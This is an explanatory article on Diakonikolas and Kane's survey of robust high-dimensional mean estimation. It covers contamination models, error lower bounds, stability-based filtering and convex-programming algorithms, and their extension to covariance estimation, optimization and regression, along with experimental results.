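# Diakonikolas and Kane's 2019 survey "Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics"

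## The survey, its contamination models and the limits on any estimator

Robust statistics deals with data that is partly wrong because of recording errors, samples from the wrong population or deliberate sabotage. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, a survey by the computer scientists Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane dated November 15, 2019, covers a young branch of the subject that develops algorithms to tolerate a fixed share of bad data and still run in reasonable time when each data point consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The survey expands a chapter they wrote for the book *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms*. Its section on tasks other than estimating a mean follows a tutorial they gave in 2019 at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. They motivate the work with biological datasets, where outliers occur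 naturally, and with data poisoning, where an attacker adds fake examples to a machine learning system's training data.

Most of the survey concerns robust mean estimation. An algorithm receives n points in d dimensions and must return a vector close, in Euclidean distance, to the unknown mean μ of a distribution. Up to a fraction ε of the points are outliers (corrupted samples), and the rest are inliers (samples drawn from that distribution). If there are no outliers and the distribution is a spherical Gaussian (with variance 1 in every direction), the sample average has an error of about √(d/n), and no estimator does better. But a single outlier, placed far enough away, can move the average arbitrarily far. Diakonikolas and Kane want an error that depends only on ε, not on d.

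John Tukey and Peter Huber started robust statistics in the 1960s. Statisticians then worked out how small an error is possible in the basic settings, but nobody could compute the estimators that achieve it unless the dimension d was small. Huber complained in 1997 that the available methods seemed unable to handle even a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2025) reports that before 2016, either the running time grew exponentially with the dimension or the error grew polynomially with it.

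Two groups independently resolved the dilemma in 2016. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (the journal-length version of their 2016 paper), gave a polynomial-time algorithm whose error on a spherical Gaussian is of order ε√log(1/ε), whatever the dimension. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, reached an error of order ε√log d, though the survey states their bound with an extra factor of √log(1/ε). The factor √log d is about 2.4 in 400 dimensions and 3.7 in a million, so it matters little in practice, and Lai and colleagues covered a wider range of distributions. Their program took a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 points in 500 dimensions. Still, at a fixed ε their bound rises without limit as d grows.

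Diakonikolas and Kane helped found the field they review. Both were on the six-author team behind the dimension-free result, and one or both of them wrote 14 of the survey's 76 references. Because the survey proves its main results, their involvement mostly affects its emphasis. Their own two techniques fill the central section, while the method of Lai and colleagues gets a paragraph in the bibliographic notes. In 2023 they followed the survey with a 300-page textbook from Cambridge University Press, *Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, and they also offer a free version online.

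### What the adversary may do

The theory treats corruption as the work of an adversary, a stand-in for the worst case. Diakonikolas and Kane define three versions.

- **Strong contamination.** The algorithm fixes a number n, and nature draws n samples from an unknown distribution X in a known family. The adversary inspects all of them, removes up to εn, and puts arbitrary points in their place. The algorithm receives the resulting n points. Here ε is below one half.
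- **Huber contamination.** Every sample comes independently from the mixture (1 − ε)X + εN, where the adversary picks the noise distribution N.
- **Total variation contamination.** Every sample comes independently from a distribution Y that the adversary picks within total variation distance ε of X. That distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that X and Y give to any one event.

What separates them is whether the adversary sees the inliers before acting, and whether it may delete as well as add.

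| Model | Sees the inliers | Adds outliers | Deletes inliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | no | yes | no |
| Total variation | no | yes | yes |
| Strong | yes | yes | yes |

The adversary's power increases down the table, apart from chance variation in the number of corrupted points. An algorithm that works under strong contamination therefore works under the other two models, and a limit that holds under Huber contamination holds under all three. This is why the survey states its algorithms for the strong model and its basic impossibility result for Huber's.

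According to *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024), letting the adversary see the sample before corrupting it increases the number of samples needed but does not change which problems are solvable, provided the data have finite precision. To protect any algorithm that works on n samples against an adversary that commits in advance, the statistician can collect a larger sample and run the algorithm on a random subset of n points. An adversary that sees the larger sample still cannot know which points the algorithm will use. In the paper's bound, the larger sample grows as n⁴, with an additional factor that depends on how many values a data point can take. Some increase is unavoidable, because some versions of testing the mean of a Gaussian take n samples against an adversary that adds points without seeing the sample and at least about n^(4/3)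 against one that sees it first. On infinite domains, the equivalence can fail. The power to delete points, by contrast, limits the accuracy that efficient algorithms seem able to reach.

Learning theorists have similar models for labelled data. In agnostic learning, the adversary may change a fraction of the labels but not the inputs. The learner looks for the rule that best fits all the data, including the corrupted part, whereas a robust estimator only has to fit the inliers. Under malicious noise, the adversary can corrupt both inputs and labels, but only in randomly selected examples. Under nasty noise, the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt after seeing the sample, so nasty noise is the labelled counterpart of strong contamination.

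### Why more data does not bring the error to zero

Robust estimation is impossible without some assumption about the clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane show this with a family of distributions on the line. Each distribution has exactly one point x with positive probability. That probability is ε, and x is also the mean. With clean data, one can find x by drawing samples until a value repeats. But an adversary who can corrupt an ε fraction of the samples can move the copies of x elsewhere. The remaining samples don't reveal the mean, because the rest of the distribution can have any shape that averages to x, and a long thin tail can shift an average while barely appearing in a finite sample.

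The theory therefore makes assumptions about the clean data, for example that they are Gaussian or have bounded variance. Even then, no estimator can guarantee an error below a certain floor for a given ε, even with unlimited data and computing time. For a spherical Gaussian, this floor is of order ε even under Huber contamination. The proof uses two Gaussians with different means that the adversary can turn into the same mixture.

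The means of two Gaussians can be chosen so that the total variation distance between their densities, p₁ and p₂, is ε/(1 − ε). Their pointwise maximum, max(p₁, p₂), then has total mass 1 + ε/(1 − ε) = 1/(1 − ε), so Y = (1 − ε)·max(p₁, p₂) is a probability density. Y is at least (1 − ε)p₁ everywhere, and the difference has mass ε. If the true density is p₁, the adversary can therefore produce Y by adding that difference as noise. The same argument works for p₂, so an algorithm cannot tell which mean is correct even with infinitely many samples from Y.

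At ε = 0.05, this construction allows means 0.132 apart, so any estimate is off by at least 0.066 in one of the two cases. The Gaussians need to differ along only one line, so this bound does not depend on the number of dimensions. An estimator is consistent if its error shrinks to zero as the data grow, and no consistent estimator exists under any of the three models.

Weaker assumptions about the uncorrupted distribution increase the error that no estimator can avoid. Moving a mass of ε from the centre of a distribution to a distance s shifts the mean by εs but changes the distribution by only ε in total variation distance, so no estimator can tell the two distributions apart under contamination of that size. The unavoidable error therefore depends on how large an s the assumptions allow. If they only bound the variance by 1, εs² can be as large as 1, so s can reach 1/√ε and the mean can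 shift by √ε. A bound on the fourth moment (the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, in any direction) limits s to about ε^(−1/4) and the shift to about ε^(3/4). For sub-Gaussian distributions, whose tails in every direction fall at least as fast as a Gaussian's, the limits are about √log(1/ε) for s and ε√log(1/ε) for the shift.

| Assumption on the clean data | Error floor, up to constants | At ε = 0.05 |
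|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 in every direction | ε | 0.05 |
| Sub-Gaussian, variance 1 in every direction | ε√log(1/ε) | about 0.087 |
| Bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | about 0.106 |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | about 0.22 |

The last column omits constants (for the Gaussian, the exact calculation above gave 0.066, not 0.05), so it is useful for comparing rows but not for predicting an estimator's actual error. The value in the bottom row is four or five times the value in the top row at 5% contamination, and more than thirty times at 0.1%. Knowing the shape of the clean data therefore reduces the error by a larger factor when contamination is rare.

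Estimators can reach all four error floors given unlimited computing time. In one dimension, the median reaches the floor for Gaussian data, and the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme points on each side and averages the rest, reaches it for the other classes. In d dimensions, one can apply such an estimator along a dense set of directions, then solve a large linear program to find a vector consistent with all the resulting estimates. The survey's version for Gaussians needs only about d/ε² samples, but the number of directions is exponential in d, so the method is impractical in high dimensions.

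### Medians in high dimension

Since the median works so well on the line, the obvious plan is to carry it over to higher dimensions. It is worth seeing how well it works first. Suppose 5% of a very large sample consists of outliers, all far above the true mean of a Gaussian with variance 1. The median of the mixture sits where 95% of the Gaussian's mass below that point makes up half the total, which is where the Gaussian's own cumulative probability is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.526. That point lies 0.066 above the mean, exactly the limit that the two-Gaussian argument sets for any estimator. (An adversary that may also delete inliers from the lower side can push the median to 0.126.)

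If an estimator takes the median of each coordinate separately in 400 dimensions, the adversary can place its outliers far out in the positive direction of every coordinate. Each median moves by only 0.066, but the errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total error is √400 × 0.066, or about 1.3, which is twenty times the floor. This error grows with √d, and more data does not reduce it.

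The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the samples, is easy to compute and fails in much the same way. Each sample in effect pulls on the estimate with the same force, however far away it is. In d dimensions a typical inlier lies about √d from the mean, so when the estimate is a distance s from the mean, the inliers pull it back with an average force of about s/√d. Outliers that all lie in one direction pull with a combined force of ε. The forces balance when s is roughly ε√d, or about 1 in the running example. Lai and colleagues proved a lower bound of this order. Kamath notes that discarding every point unusually far from the bulk and averaging the rest does no better, because the adversary can place its outliers as far away as typical inliers.

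Tukey's median avoids the factor √d. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data on one side of any flat cut through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. Because it is central in every direction, errors do not accumulate across coordinates. For spherical Gaussians its error is of order √(d/n) + ε, the best possible up to constants. But having to check every direction makes it impractical to compute. The problem is NP-hard in general, and the heuristics that approximate the median get worse as the dimension rises. Diakonikolas and Kane report similar hardness results for essentially every classical robust estimator. The algorithms of 2016 avoid this difficulty by looking only for directions in which the data have suspiciously large variance.

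### Newer models of contamination

The survey ends by calling for researchers to rethink the old contamination models and develop new ones that lead to practical algorithms. By 2026 two alternative models had a substantial theory, much of it developed by Diakonikolas, Kane and their co-authors, although others had introduced both models. Both restrict the adversary's choice of outliers, which makes consistent estimation possible for Gaussian data.

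Under realizable contamination, a model from 2024, the adversary can hide samples but cannot add or alter them. For each possible value x, it picks a probability between 0 and ε that a sample with that value goes missing. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) explains why this restriction matters. Hiding removes at most a fraction ε of the density at any point. Two Gaussians with means a distance ρ apart have nearly equal densities around the centre, where the adversary can disguise the difference, but far enough into the tails the ratio of their densities is too large for hiding to mask. With ε = 0.05 and a target error of ρ = 0.01, that happens about 5.1 standard deviations from the mean. Only about one clean sample in 3.5 million lies that far out, so estimating the mean this accurately takes a lot of data.

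An estimator can reach any accuracy this way, even when ε is above one half and the adversary may hide most of the sample. In *High-dimensional estimation with missing data*, Verchand, Pensia and colleagues (2026) find that, for a fixed ε, the number of samples needed is roughly d·e^(1/ρ²). They also give evidence that efficient algorithms need far more, roughly d^(1/ρ²).

Under mean-shift contamination, the adversary can add outliers, but each must be an ordinary sample moved to a different centre. With probability 1 − ε the algorithm receives μ + y, where y is random noise from a known distribution with mean zero. Otherwise it receives z + y, where the adversary chose z. Because the noise has the same known distribution in every sample, one can remove its effect given enough data and recover the distribution of the centres, which has weight 1 − ε at μ. Earlier statistical methods could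 do this for Gaussian noise, but they took exponential time in high dimensions. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient algorithm. It reaches any error ρ with up to 49% contamination, in time polynomial in the number of samples. It needs roughly d/ρ² samples plus a term exponential in 1/ρ², which is unavoidable even in one dimension.

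A year later, *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) analysed other kinds of noise. It uses the characteristic function, which describes a distribution by its content at each frequency. Adding noise multiplies the frequency content of the centres by that of the noise. The algorithm divides to undo this, but the division is unreliable at frequencies where the noise has almost no content. A Gaussian's content falls off extremely fast, so the number of samples needed is exponential in (ε/ρ)². Ignoring constants, an error of ε/2 takes few samples, but an error of ε/10 takes too many to be practical. Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak in the middle, keeps more content at high frequencies, and about dε²/ρ⁴ samples suffice. Uniform noise on an interval has sharp edges and needs only about 1/ρ samples in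 one dimension. Consistency is again impossible for smooth distributions with no content above some frequency, such as the one with density proportional to (sin πx / πx)², even though the adversary can only shift the centres.

Both models are restricted forms of Huber's model, if a missing sample counts as an outlier. They suit surveys that some people fail to return, or measurements that share one source of noise. Neither covers a data poisoner who can insert arbitrary points, and the lower bounds in the table still hold against that adversary.

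## Stability, convex programming and filtering

Deleting the most distant points fails in high dimensions because outliers can lie at the same distance from the mean as typical inliers, about √400 = 20 for a spherical Gaussian in 400 dimensions. Diakonikolas and Kane instead build their algorithms on the observation that outliers must be displaced in a common direction to move the mean, which increases the variance along that direction.

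Suppose 5% of a large sample consists of outliers, all 20 away from the true mean in the same direction. Individually they look like inliers, but together they shift the sample mean by 0.05 × 20 = 1 and raise the variance along their shared direction from 1 to about 20. An algorithm can find that direction by computing the top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix, the direction in which the data vary most. The top eigenvalue is the variance in that direction.

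The adversary can hide the outliers better by moving them closer to the mean. At a distance of 2 they raise the variance only to about 1.14, which is hard to notice because the top eigenvalue of 100,000 clean points in 400 dimensions is already about 1.13 by chance. But these outliers shift the mean by only 0.1, which is near the error floor. In general, if an ε fraction of outliers shifts the mean by δ, they must lie an average of δ/ε away in the direction of the shift, so they add about ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction.

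Outliers at distance 20 from the mean in random directions may be impossible to tell from inliers, but their effects mostly cancel. In a sample of 100,000, 5,000 of them would shift the mean by about 0.014, so an algorithm can safely leave them in.

### Stability and the certificate

To turn this into a proof, Diakonikolas and Kane state what they need from the clean data. A finite set S of points is (ε, δ)-stable around the true mean μ if two conditions hold for every unit vector v and every subset S′ that keeps at least a 1 − ε fraction of S:

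- **Mean condition:** the average of v·(x − μ) over S′ is at most δ in absolute value.
- **Variance condition:** the average of (v·(x − μ))² over S′ differs from 1 by at most δ²/ε.

Stability means that deleting any ε fraction of the inliers barely changes the mean or the variance in any direction. In a very large Gaussian sample with ε = 0.05, removing the top 5% of points along some direction shifts the mean the most, by 0.109. The variance changes the most when the 5% of points furthest from the mean in either direction along a line are removed, which lowers it from 1 to 0.76. Both conditions then hold with δ of about 0.11.

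| Clean distribution | δ, up to constants | Samples needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, variance 1 in every direction | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² |
| Bounded k-th moments, variance 1 in every direction | ε^(1−1/k) | d/ε^(2−2/k) |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | d/ε |

These values of δ match the error floors for the same classes, so an algorithm with error of order δ is as good as possible up to constants. (Gaussians are the exception, since their floor is ε.)

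The lower two rows need a correction, which Diakonikolas and Kane made in *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation*, a chapter of their 2023 textbook. A distribution with bounded variance may produce an inlier at distance √(dn) from the mean about once in n samples. That one point raises the sample variance in its direction to about d, so the full set of inliers is not stable. But a subset containing at least a 1 − ε fraction of the inliers is stable, and the algorithms can treat the rest as extra outliers. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia proved in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* that a large stable subset exists except with exponentially small probability.

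Both of the survey's algorithms rely on a lemma for certifying that the sample mean is close to the true mean μ. Let T be the data after an adversary has corrupted an ε fraction of a stable set. If the top eigenvalue of T's covariance matrix is at most 1 + λ, the sample mean of T lies within O(δ + √(ελ)) of μ. An algorithm can compute this eigenvalue from T without knowing which points are outliers.

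1. Split T into the surviving inliers and the outliers, and let D be the distance between the means of the two groups.
2. Look at the variance of T along the line that joins those means. It is the sum of (1 − ε) times the inliers' variance, ε times the outliers' variance, and ε(1 − ε)D² for the gap between the groups.
3. Stability keeps the inliers' variance above roughly 1 − δ²/ε, and the outliers' variance cannot be negative. Since the total is at most 1 + λ, the gap term is at most of order λ + δ²/ε. Hence D is at most of order δ/ε + √(λ/ε).
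4. The sample mean is εD away from the mean of the surviving inliers, which is itself within δ of μ. Adding the two distances gives O(δ + √(ελ)).

With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.11 and a top eigenvalue of 1.14, these inequalities limit the error to about 0.26. The outliers at distance 2 produced the same eigenvalue with an error of only 0.1. The bound is looser because it also covers an adversary that deletes extreme inliers, which lowers the variance and so allows outliers to be further away for the same eigenvalue.

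### Convex programming

When the top eigenvalue is too large, the algorithm has to change the data until it is small. Diakonikolas and colleagues introduced two ways to do this in 2016. One is convex programming, which searches for weights on the data points that make the eigenvalue small. The weights add up to 1, and none may exceed 1/((1 − ε)n), the weight each remaining point would have if the algorithm deleted εn of the n points and averaged the rest. This cap stops the algorithm from lowering the variance by putting all the weight on a few points.

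Good weights exist, because equal weights on the surviving inliers and zero on the outliers give a weighted covariance with top eigenvalue at most about 1 + δ²/ε. The algorithm cannot identify these weights, but others also work. If the inliers are stable against the removal of a 3ε fraction, a version of the certificate applies to any weights under the cap, so any such weighting with a small top eigenvalue has a mean close to μ.

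Efficient methods exist for finding a point in a convex set, which is a set that contains the whole line segment between any two of its members. The capped weights form a convex set, but the weightings with small variance do not. For example, if one cluster of points is at 0 and another is at 10, putting all the weight on either cluster gives a variance of 0, while splitting it evenly gives 25. This happens because variance is measured from the weighted mean, which moves with the weights. If the centre were fixed, the average squared distance from it would be linear in the weights, and the constraint would be convex.

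The algorithm therefore keeps the centre fixed. Suppose the current weights W have mean μ_W and variance 1 + λ in some direction v, with λ much larger than δ²/ε. Define L as the weighted average of (v·(x − μ_W))², where the weights vary but μ_W does not. At W, L equals 1 + λ. At the ideal weights, L equals their variance along v, which is at most about 1 + δ²/ε, plus the squared distance along v between their mean and μ_W. By the certificate, that squared distance is at most of order ελ, which is far below λ when ε is small. L is therefore smaller at the ideal weights than at W, so the ideal weights lie strictly on one side of the hyperplane where L equals 1 + λ. The algorithm can compute this hyperplane without the ideal weights and discard everything on the other side.

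The ellipsoid method uses such cuts to search for suitable weights. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains the ideal weights, tests the centre, cuts, and encloses what remains in a slightly smaller ellipsoid. After polynomially many rounds, it finds weights whose weighted covariance has a small top eigenvalue, and the final error is of order δ. The method requires only stability, but it is very slow because the search space has one dimension per sample and each cut shrinks the ellipsoid only a little. At d = 400 and ε = 0.05, d/ε² is 160,000 samples, so the matrix that describes the ellipsoid would have more than 25 billion entries.

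### Filtering

Filtering is the method people use in practice. It computes the top eigenvector, deletes points that lie far out along it, and repeats until the top eigenvalue is small. The hard part is choosing which points to delete.

The basic filter is for data whose tails are known. For a Gaussian, it assumes that in every direction at most an e^(−t²/2) fraction of the inliers lie further than 2t + 2 from the mean, for every t > 0. It then looks for a t at which the fraction of the corrupted data beyond that distance is at least four times this limit (after a small allowance for the error in the sample mean), and deletes all the points beyond that distance. Fewer than a third of the deleted points are inliers. Such a t must exist whenever the variance is too large, because if the tails were thin everywhere, an ε fraction of outliers could add only about ε log(1/ε) to the variance.

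This tail condition is too strict as the survey states it. In 400 dimensions, every inlier is about 20 from the mean along its own direction, and the condition allows only a fraction e^(−40.5) of the sample to be that far out in any one direction. The sample would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ points for a single inlier to be that small a fraction. Diakonikolas and Kane note in their textbook that the condition can require exponentially many samples, and they fix it by adding a small slack term to the limit.

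If the clean data are assumed only to have bounded variance, their tails may be heavy, and a fixed cutoff of this kind does not seem to reach the best possible error. The randomized filter instead gives each point a score f(x) ≥ 0 and deletes it with probability f(x)/max f. The sum of the scores over all the data must be at least twice their sum over the inliers, so that in expectation the filter deletes at least as many outliers as inliers. The universal filter computes such scores using stability alone. The version below uses a single random threshold for all the deletions in a round.

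```
input: data T, contamination fraction ε, tolerance λ
repeat:
    m ← sample mean of T
    ν, v ← top eigenvalue and unit eigenvector of the covariance of T
    if ν ≤ 1 + λ: return m
    g(x) ← (v · (x − m))²  for every x in T
    f(x) ← g(x) for the ε|T| points with the largest g, and 0 for the rest
    draw y uniformly between 0 and the largest f
    delete every x in T with f(x) ≥ y
```

Setting most scores to zero matters because the inliers' scores could otherwise easily add up to more than the outliers'. The squared distances g average about 1 over Gaussian inliers, while the outliers may raise the variance by only a few tenths. The most extreme 5% of the inliers contribute just 0.28 of that 1. Stability keeps this contribution small in general, because deleting those points from a stable set would hardly change the variance.

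The filter also deletes inliers, sometimes before it deletes any outliers. For example, the earlier sample of 100,000, with outliers at distance 20, could have inliers with heavier tails, 19 of them at distance 60 along the same line, split between the two sides. The sample mean is at 1, so the outliers score 19² = 361 and the furthest inliers score 61² = 3,721. About nine times in ten, the random threshold is above 361, and the round deletes some of those 19 inliers and nothing else. Otherwise, it deletes nearly all of the 5,000 outliers. On average, the round removes about 480 outliers and 18 inliers.

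To show that the filter is unlikely to remove too many inliers over many rounds, the proof tracks the number of inliers lost so far plus the number of outliers still present. This total starts at no more than εn, never becomes negative, and has an expected change of at most zero in each round. Such a sequence is called a supermartingale, and by a standard inequality it has at most a one-in-three chance of ever exceeding 3εn. So with probability at least 2/3, enough inliers survive for the certificate to apply when the filter stops. The survey mistakenly calls the sequence a "sub-martingale", the term for one that tends to rise, and gets the sign of its expected change wrong. The textbook corrects both errors.

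Two variants improve on those odds. Deleting each point independently makes the probability of failure exponentially small in εn. Reducing each point's weight in proportion to its score, instead of deleting it, removes the randomness but may take as many as εn rounds. Diakonikolas and Kane report that on real datasets the randomized filter usually finishes in a handful of rounds.

Diakonikolas and Kane trace the idea of projecting on the top eigenvector to Klivans, Long and Servedio, who used it in 2009 to learn linear separators (rules that classify points by which side of a hyperplane they fall on) under malicious noise. The 2009 filter removed only outliers. A cutoff that spares every inlier must lie beyond the most extreme one, so the adversary can place outliers just inside it, and the resulting error grows with the logarithm of the dimension. Later filters made the error independent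 of dimension by accepting the loss of some inliers.

### Experiments

In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) found that a direct implementation of the 2016 filter often removed no outliers because its thresholds were too conservative. They tuned the tail bound by binary search until the filter deleted between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the data. In tests with 10% outliers, 100 to 400 dimensions and 1,000 samples per dimension, the tuned filter's error was almost identical to the error from averaging only the inliers.

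The best-known experiment by Diakonikolas and colleagues used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. An earlier study had shown that projecting such data onto the two directions of largest variance produces a recognisable map of Europe. They took a 20-dimensional version of the data, rotated it at random and added artificial points. Half of each added point's coordinates were 0, 1 or 2 and the other half 2 or 3, all divided by 24, so the added points clustered away from the real ones. They then estimated the covariance matrix with a version of the filter that uses fourth moments, and projected the data onto the two directions of largest variance in that estimate.

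A small amount of this noise destroyed the map. The filter recovered most of it, and the method of Lai and colleagues did too, with somewhat more distortion. Simple pruning, random subsampling and three methods for robust principal component analysis failed. The filter also removed data from real people, mainly from Eastern Europe and Turkey, which had only four data points. The researchers designed the noise themselves and judged the maps by eye, so the experiment is more a demonstration than a measurement. Still, it shows that filtering can, in practice, remove members of a small subpopulation because they look like contamination.

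Many modern datasets have far fewer than 1,000 samples per dimension. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) compared estimators on Gaussian data in 500 dimensions with 10% outliers and 500 or 200 samples.

| Estimator | Error, 500 samples | Error, 200 samples | Seconds, 500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 2.47 | 2.74 | 0.0002 |
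| Original filter | 13.49 | 17.06 | 0.48 |
| Filter with corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 | 0.20 |
| Lai and colleagues | 1.14 | 1.76 | 0.81 |
| Gradient descent | 1.08 | 1.68 | 82 |

The original filter did much worse than no protection. It stops once the top eigenvalue falls below 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is 1.69 here, but 500 clean points in 500 dimensions have a top eigenvalue of about 4, so it keeps deleting good data. Its error was 13.49, which is what one would expect from averaging about three inliers. Anderson and Phillips raised the threshold to (1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)² to allow for sampling noise, and the error fell to 1.07, close to the 1.05 expected from averaging the 450 inliers. With the same change, a related method that scores points in many directions at once had an error of 1.04. When the adversary only deleted inliers, no estimator beat the sample mean.

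### Gradient descent and the one-third threshold

The survey ends by calling for mathematical links to neighbouring fields, including non-convex optimization, the study of minimization problems that may have misleading local solutions. Within months, Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020) made one such link in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation via Gradient Descent*. They dropped the separating hyperplanes and minimized the top eigenvalue directly over the capped weights. Although the problem is not convex, they proved that any approximate stationary point, where small changes to the weights bring almost no improvement, gives a near-optimal estimate of the mean, so plain gradient descent works. The method closely resembles filtering because, up to a constant shared by all points, the gradient with respect to a point's weight is (v·(x − m))², the squared distance that the universal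 filter uses as its score.

Later work by Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt showed that stationary points are reliable when ε is below 1/3 and can be arbitrarily bad from 1/3 upwards. To see why, suppose the inliers are at 0 and the outliers are clustered far away, and let q be the outliers' share of the weight. The variance is proportional to q(1 − q), which falls as q moves away from one half. The cap limits q to at most ε/(1 − ε), which exceeds one half exactly when ε exceeds 1/3. Lowering the variance therefore always takes weight from the outliers when ε is below 1/3, but above that threshold, a search that starts with more than half the weight on the outliers will converge to a solution that favours them.

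Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, explain why the descent succeeds below the threshold. The problem would be convex if the variance were measured around the true mean, which is unknown. They prove that the gradient computed around the weighted mean is accurate enough to guide a search on this convex problem. Their guarantee covers four simple reweighting methods, each computing one top eigenvector per step, as long as the share of weight they may trim (set slightly above ε) stays below 1/3. The threshold also appeared in numerical experiments with all four methods.

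Three of the four methods don't need to be given the number of bounded moments of the clean distribution or the bounds themselves, which earlier algorithms of this type generally required. The fourth needs a bound on the variance for its tuning. All four reach the best error that any of the distribution's moment bounds allows, provided the covariance matrix is known or the variance is the same in every direction. For a general unknown covariance, an extra error of order √ε remains, however light the tails are.

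## How the survey builds other tasks on mean estimation

Many other tasks reduce to estimating a mean, and Diakonikolas and Kane organize the rest of the field around this fact. To solve a new problem, one either finds a quantity whose mean gives the answer and estimates that mean robustly, or adapts the filter.

| Task | What the algorithm examines | Extra assumption | Error, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
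| Stochastic optimization | gradients of the loss | gradients have bounded variance | √ε, in the gradient |
| Covariance of a Gaussian | the products XXᵀ | fourth moments follow from the covariance | ε log(1/ε) |
| Sparse mean of a Gaussian | variance in sparse directions | at most k non-zero coordinates in the mean | ε, up to logarithms |
| List-decodable mean of a Gaussian | several overlapping subsets | a known share α of inliers | √(log(1/α)/α) |

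### Optimization and regression

Training a model usually means minimizing an average loss. Each data point has a loss f(w) that depends on the model's parameters w, and the aim is to minimize F(w), the average of f(w) over the clean distribution. Mean estimation is the special case where the loss is the squared distance between w and the data point.

Gradient descent repeatedly moves w against the gradient of F, which is the mean of the gradients of the individual losses. A single outlier can ruin that mean, so the fix is to estimate it robustly at every step. If the clean gradients have bounded variance in every direction, each estimate is off by at most about √ε, and the descent ends at a point where the gradient of F has size at most about √ε. For a convex loss, such a point is close to optimal.

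Running a robust estimator at every step is slow, however. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, proposed an algorithm that filters only after training has finished:

1. Train on the current data in the ordinary way, until the average gradient is close to zero.
2. Compute each point's gradient at the learned parameters, and find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
3. If the variance in that direction is small, stop. Otherwise, filter the points along it and return to step 1.

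When the variance of the gradients is small, the certificate from mean estimation guarantees that the average gradient over the data is close to the gradient of F. Training has already made the average gradient nearly zero, so the gradient of F is small too. When the variance is large, filtering leaves cleaner data, on average, for the next round of training. Sever can therefore make an existing training routine robust to outliers without changing the routine itself.

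Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on detecting spam in emails from the energy company Enron and on predicting how strongly candidate drugs act on a protein. They compared it with six baselines, one of which removed nothing.

| Test | Without outliers | Baselines | Sever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, 1% outliers: classification error | 3% | 13.4–20.5% | 7.3% |
| Drugs, 10% outliers: mean squared error | 1.23 | 1.51–2.33 | 1.42 |

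With 3% outliers, Sever's worst error on spam rose to 13.5%. In six of the 48 attacks at that level, the model classified some outliers correctly at first, so their gradients were zero and the filter could not detect them until other outliers had been removed. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% in all six. The experiments used a simplified filter that removes a fixed share of the points in each round. The researchers set that share from the true number of outliers and tuned the models on clean data, neither of which is possible with real contamination.

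In linear regression, the variance assumption requires the covariates x to have bounded fourth moments. Suppose y = β·x + e, where e is independent noise with variance 1. The gradient of the squared loss at w is 2((w − β)·x − e)x, and its variance involves fourth powers of x. The mean gradient is 2E[xxᵀ](w − β). If x also varies by at least a constant amount in every direction, a small mean gradient means that w is close to β, and the final error is of order √ε. A poor starting point does little harm, because each pass reduces an error of R to about √ε·R until the error reaches that order.

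Diakonikolas and Kane explicitly left open the problem of finding a faster general optimizer that uses as few samples and as few calls to the training routine as possible. In *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024) solved the sample-size part of this problem for convex losses. They prove that about d/ε samples are enough to reduce the excess loss to order √ε, and that this is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

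Gao and colleagues also found a mistake in the proof of Sever's sample bound. The corrected bound is about dL²/(εσ²) + dL⁴/σ⁴, where σ² bounds the variance of the gradients in any direction and L bounds the distance of any single gradient from the average. If the variance is near σ² in all directions, L is at least about σ√d. At d = 400 and ε = 0.05, Sever's bound is then about 67 million samples and the new algorithm's is 8,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Sever's bound is this large because its proof requires a single set of inliers that behaves well at every w. The new algorithm rounds w to the nearest point of a fine grid before estimating the gradient, and allows a different set of inliers at each grid point.

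Their algorithm returns to estimating a robust gradient at every step, so it doesn't show how few training runs suffice. For the related problem of learning a classification rule from contaminated examples, *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) gives an algorithm that makes only polynomially many calls to a training routine. The smallest number of training runs that suffices for the survey's general problem still seems to be unknown.

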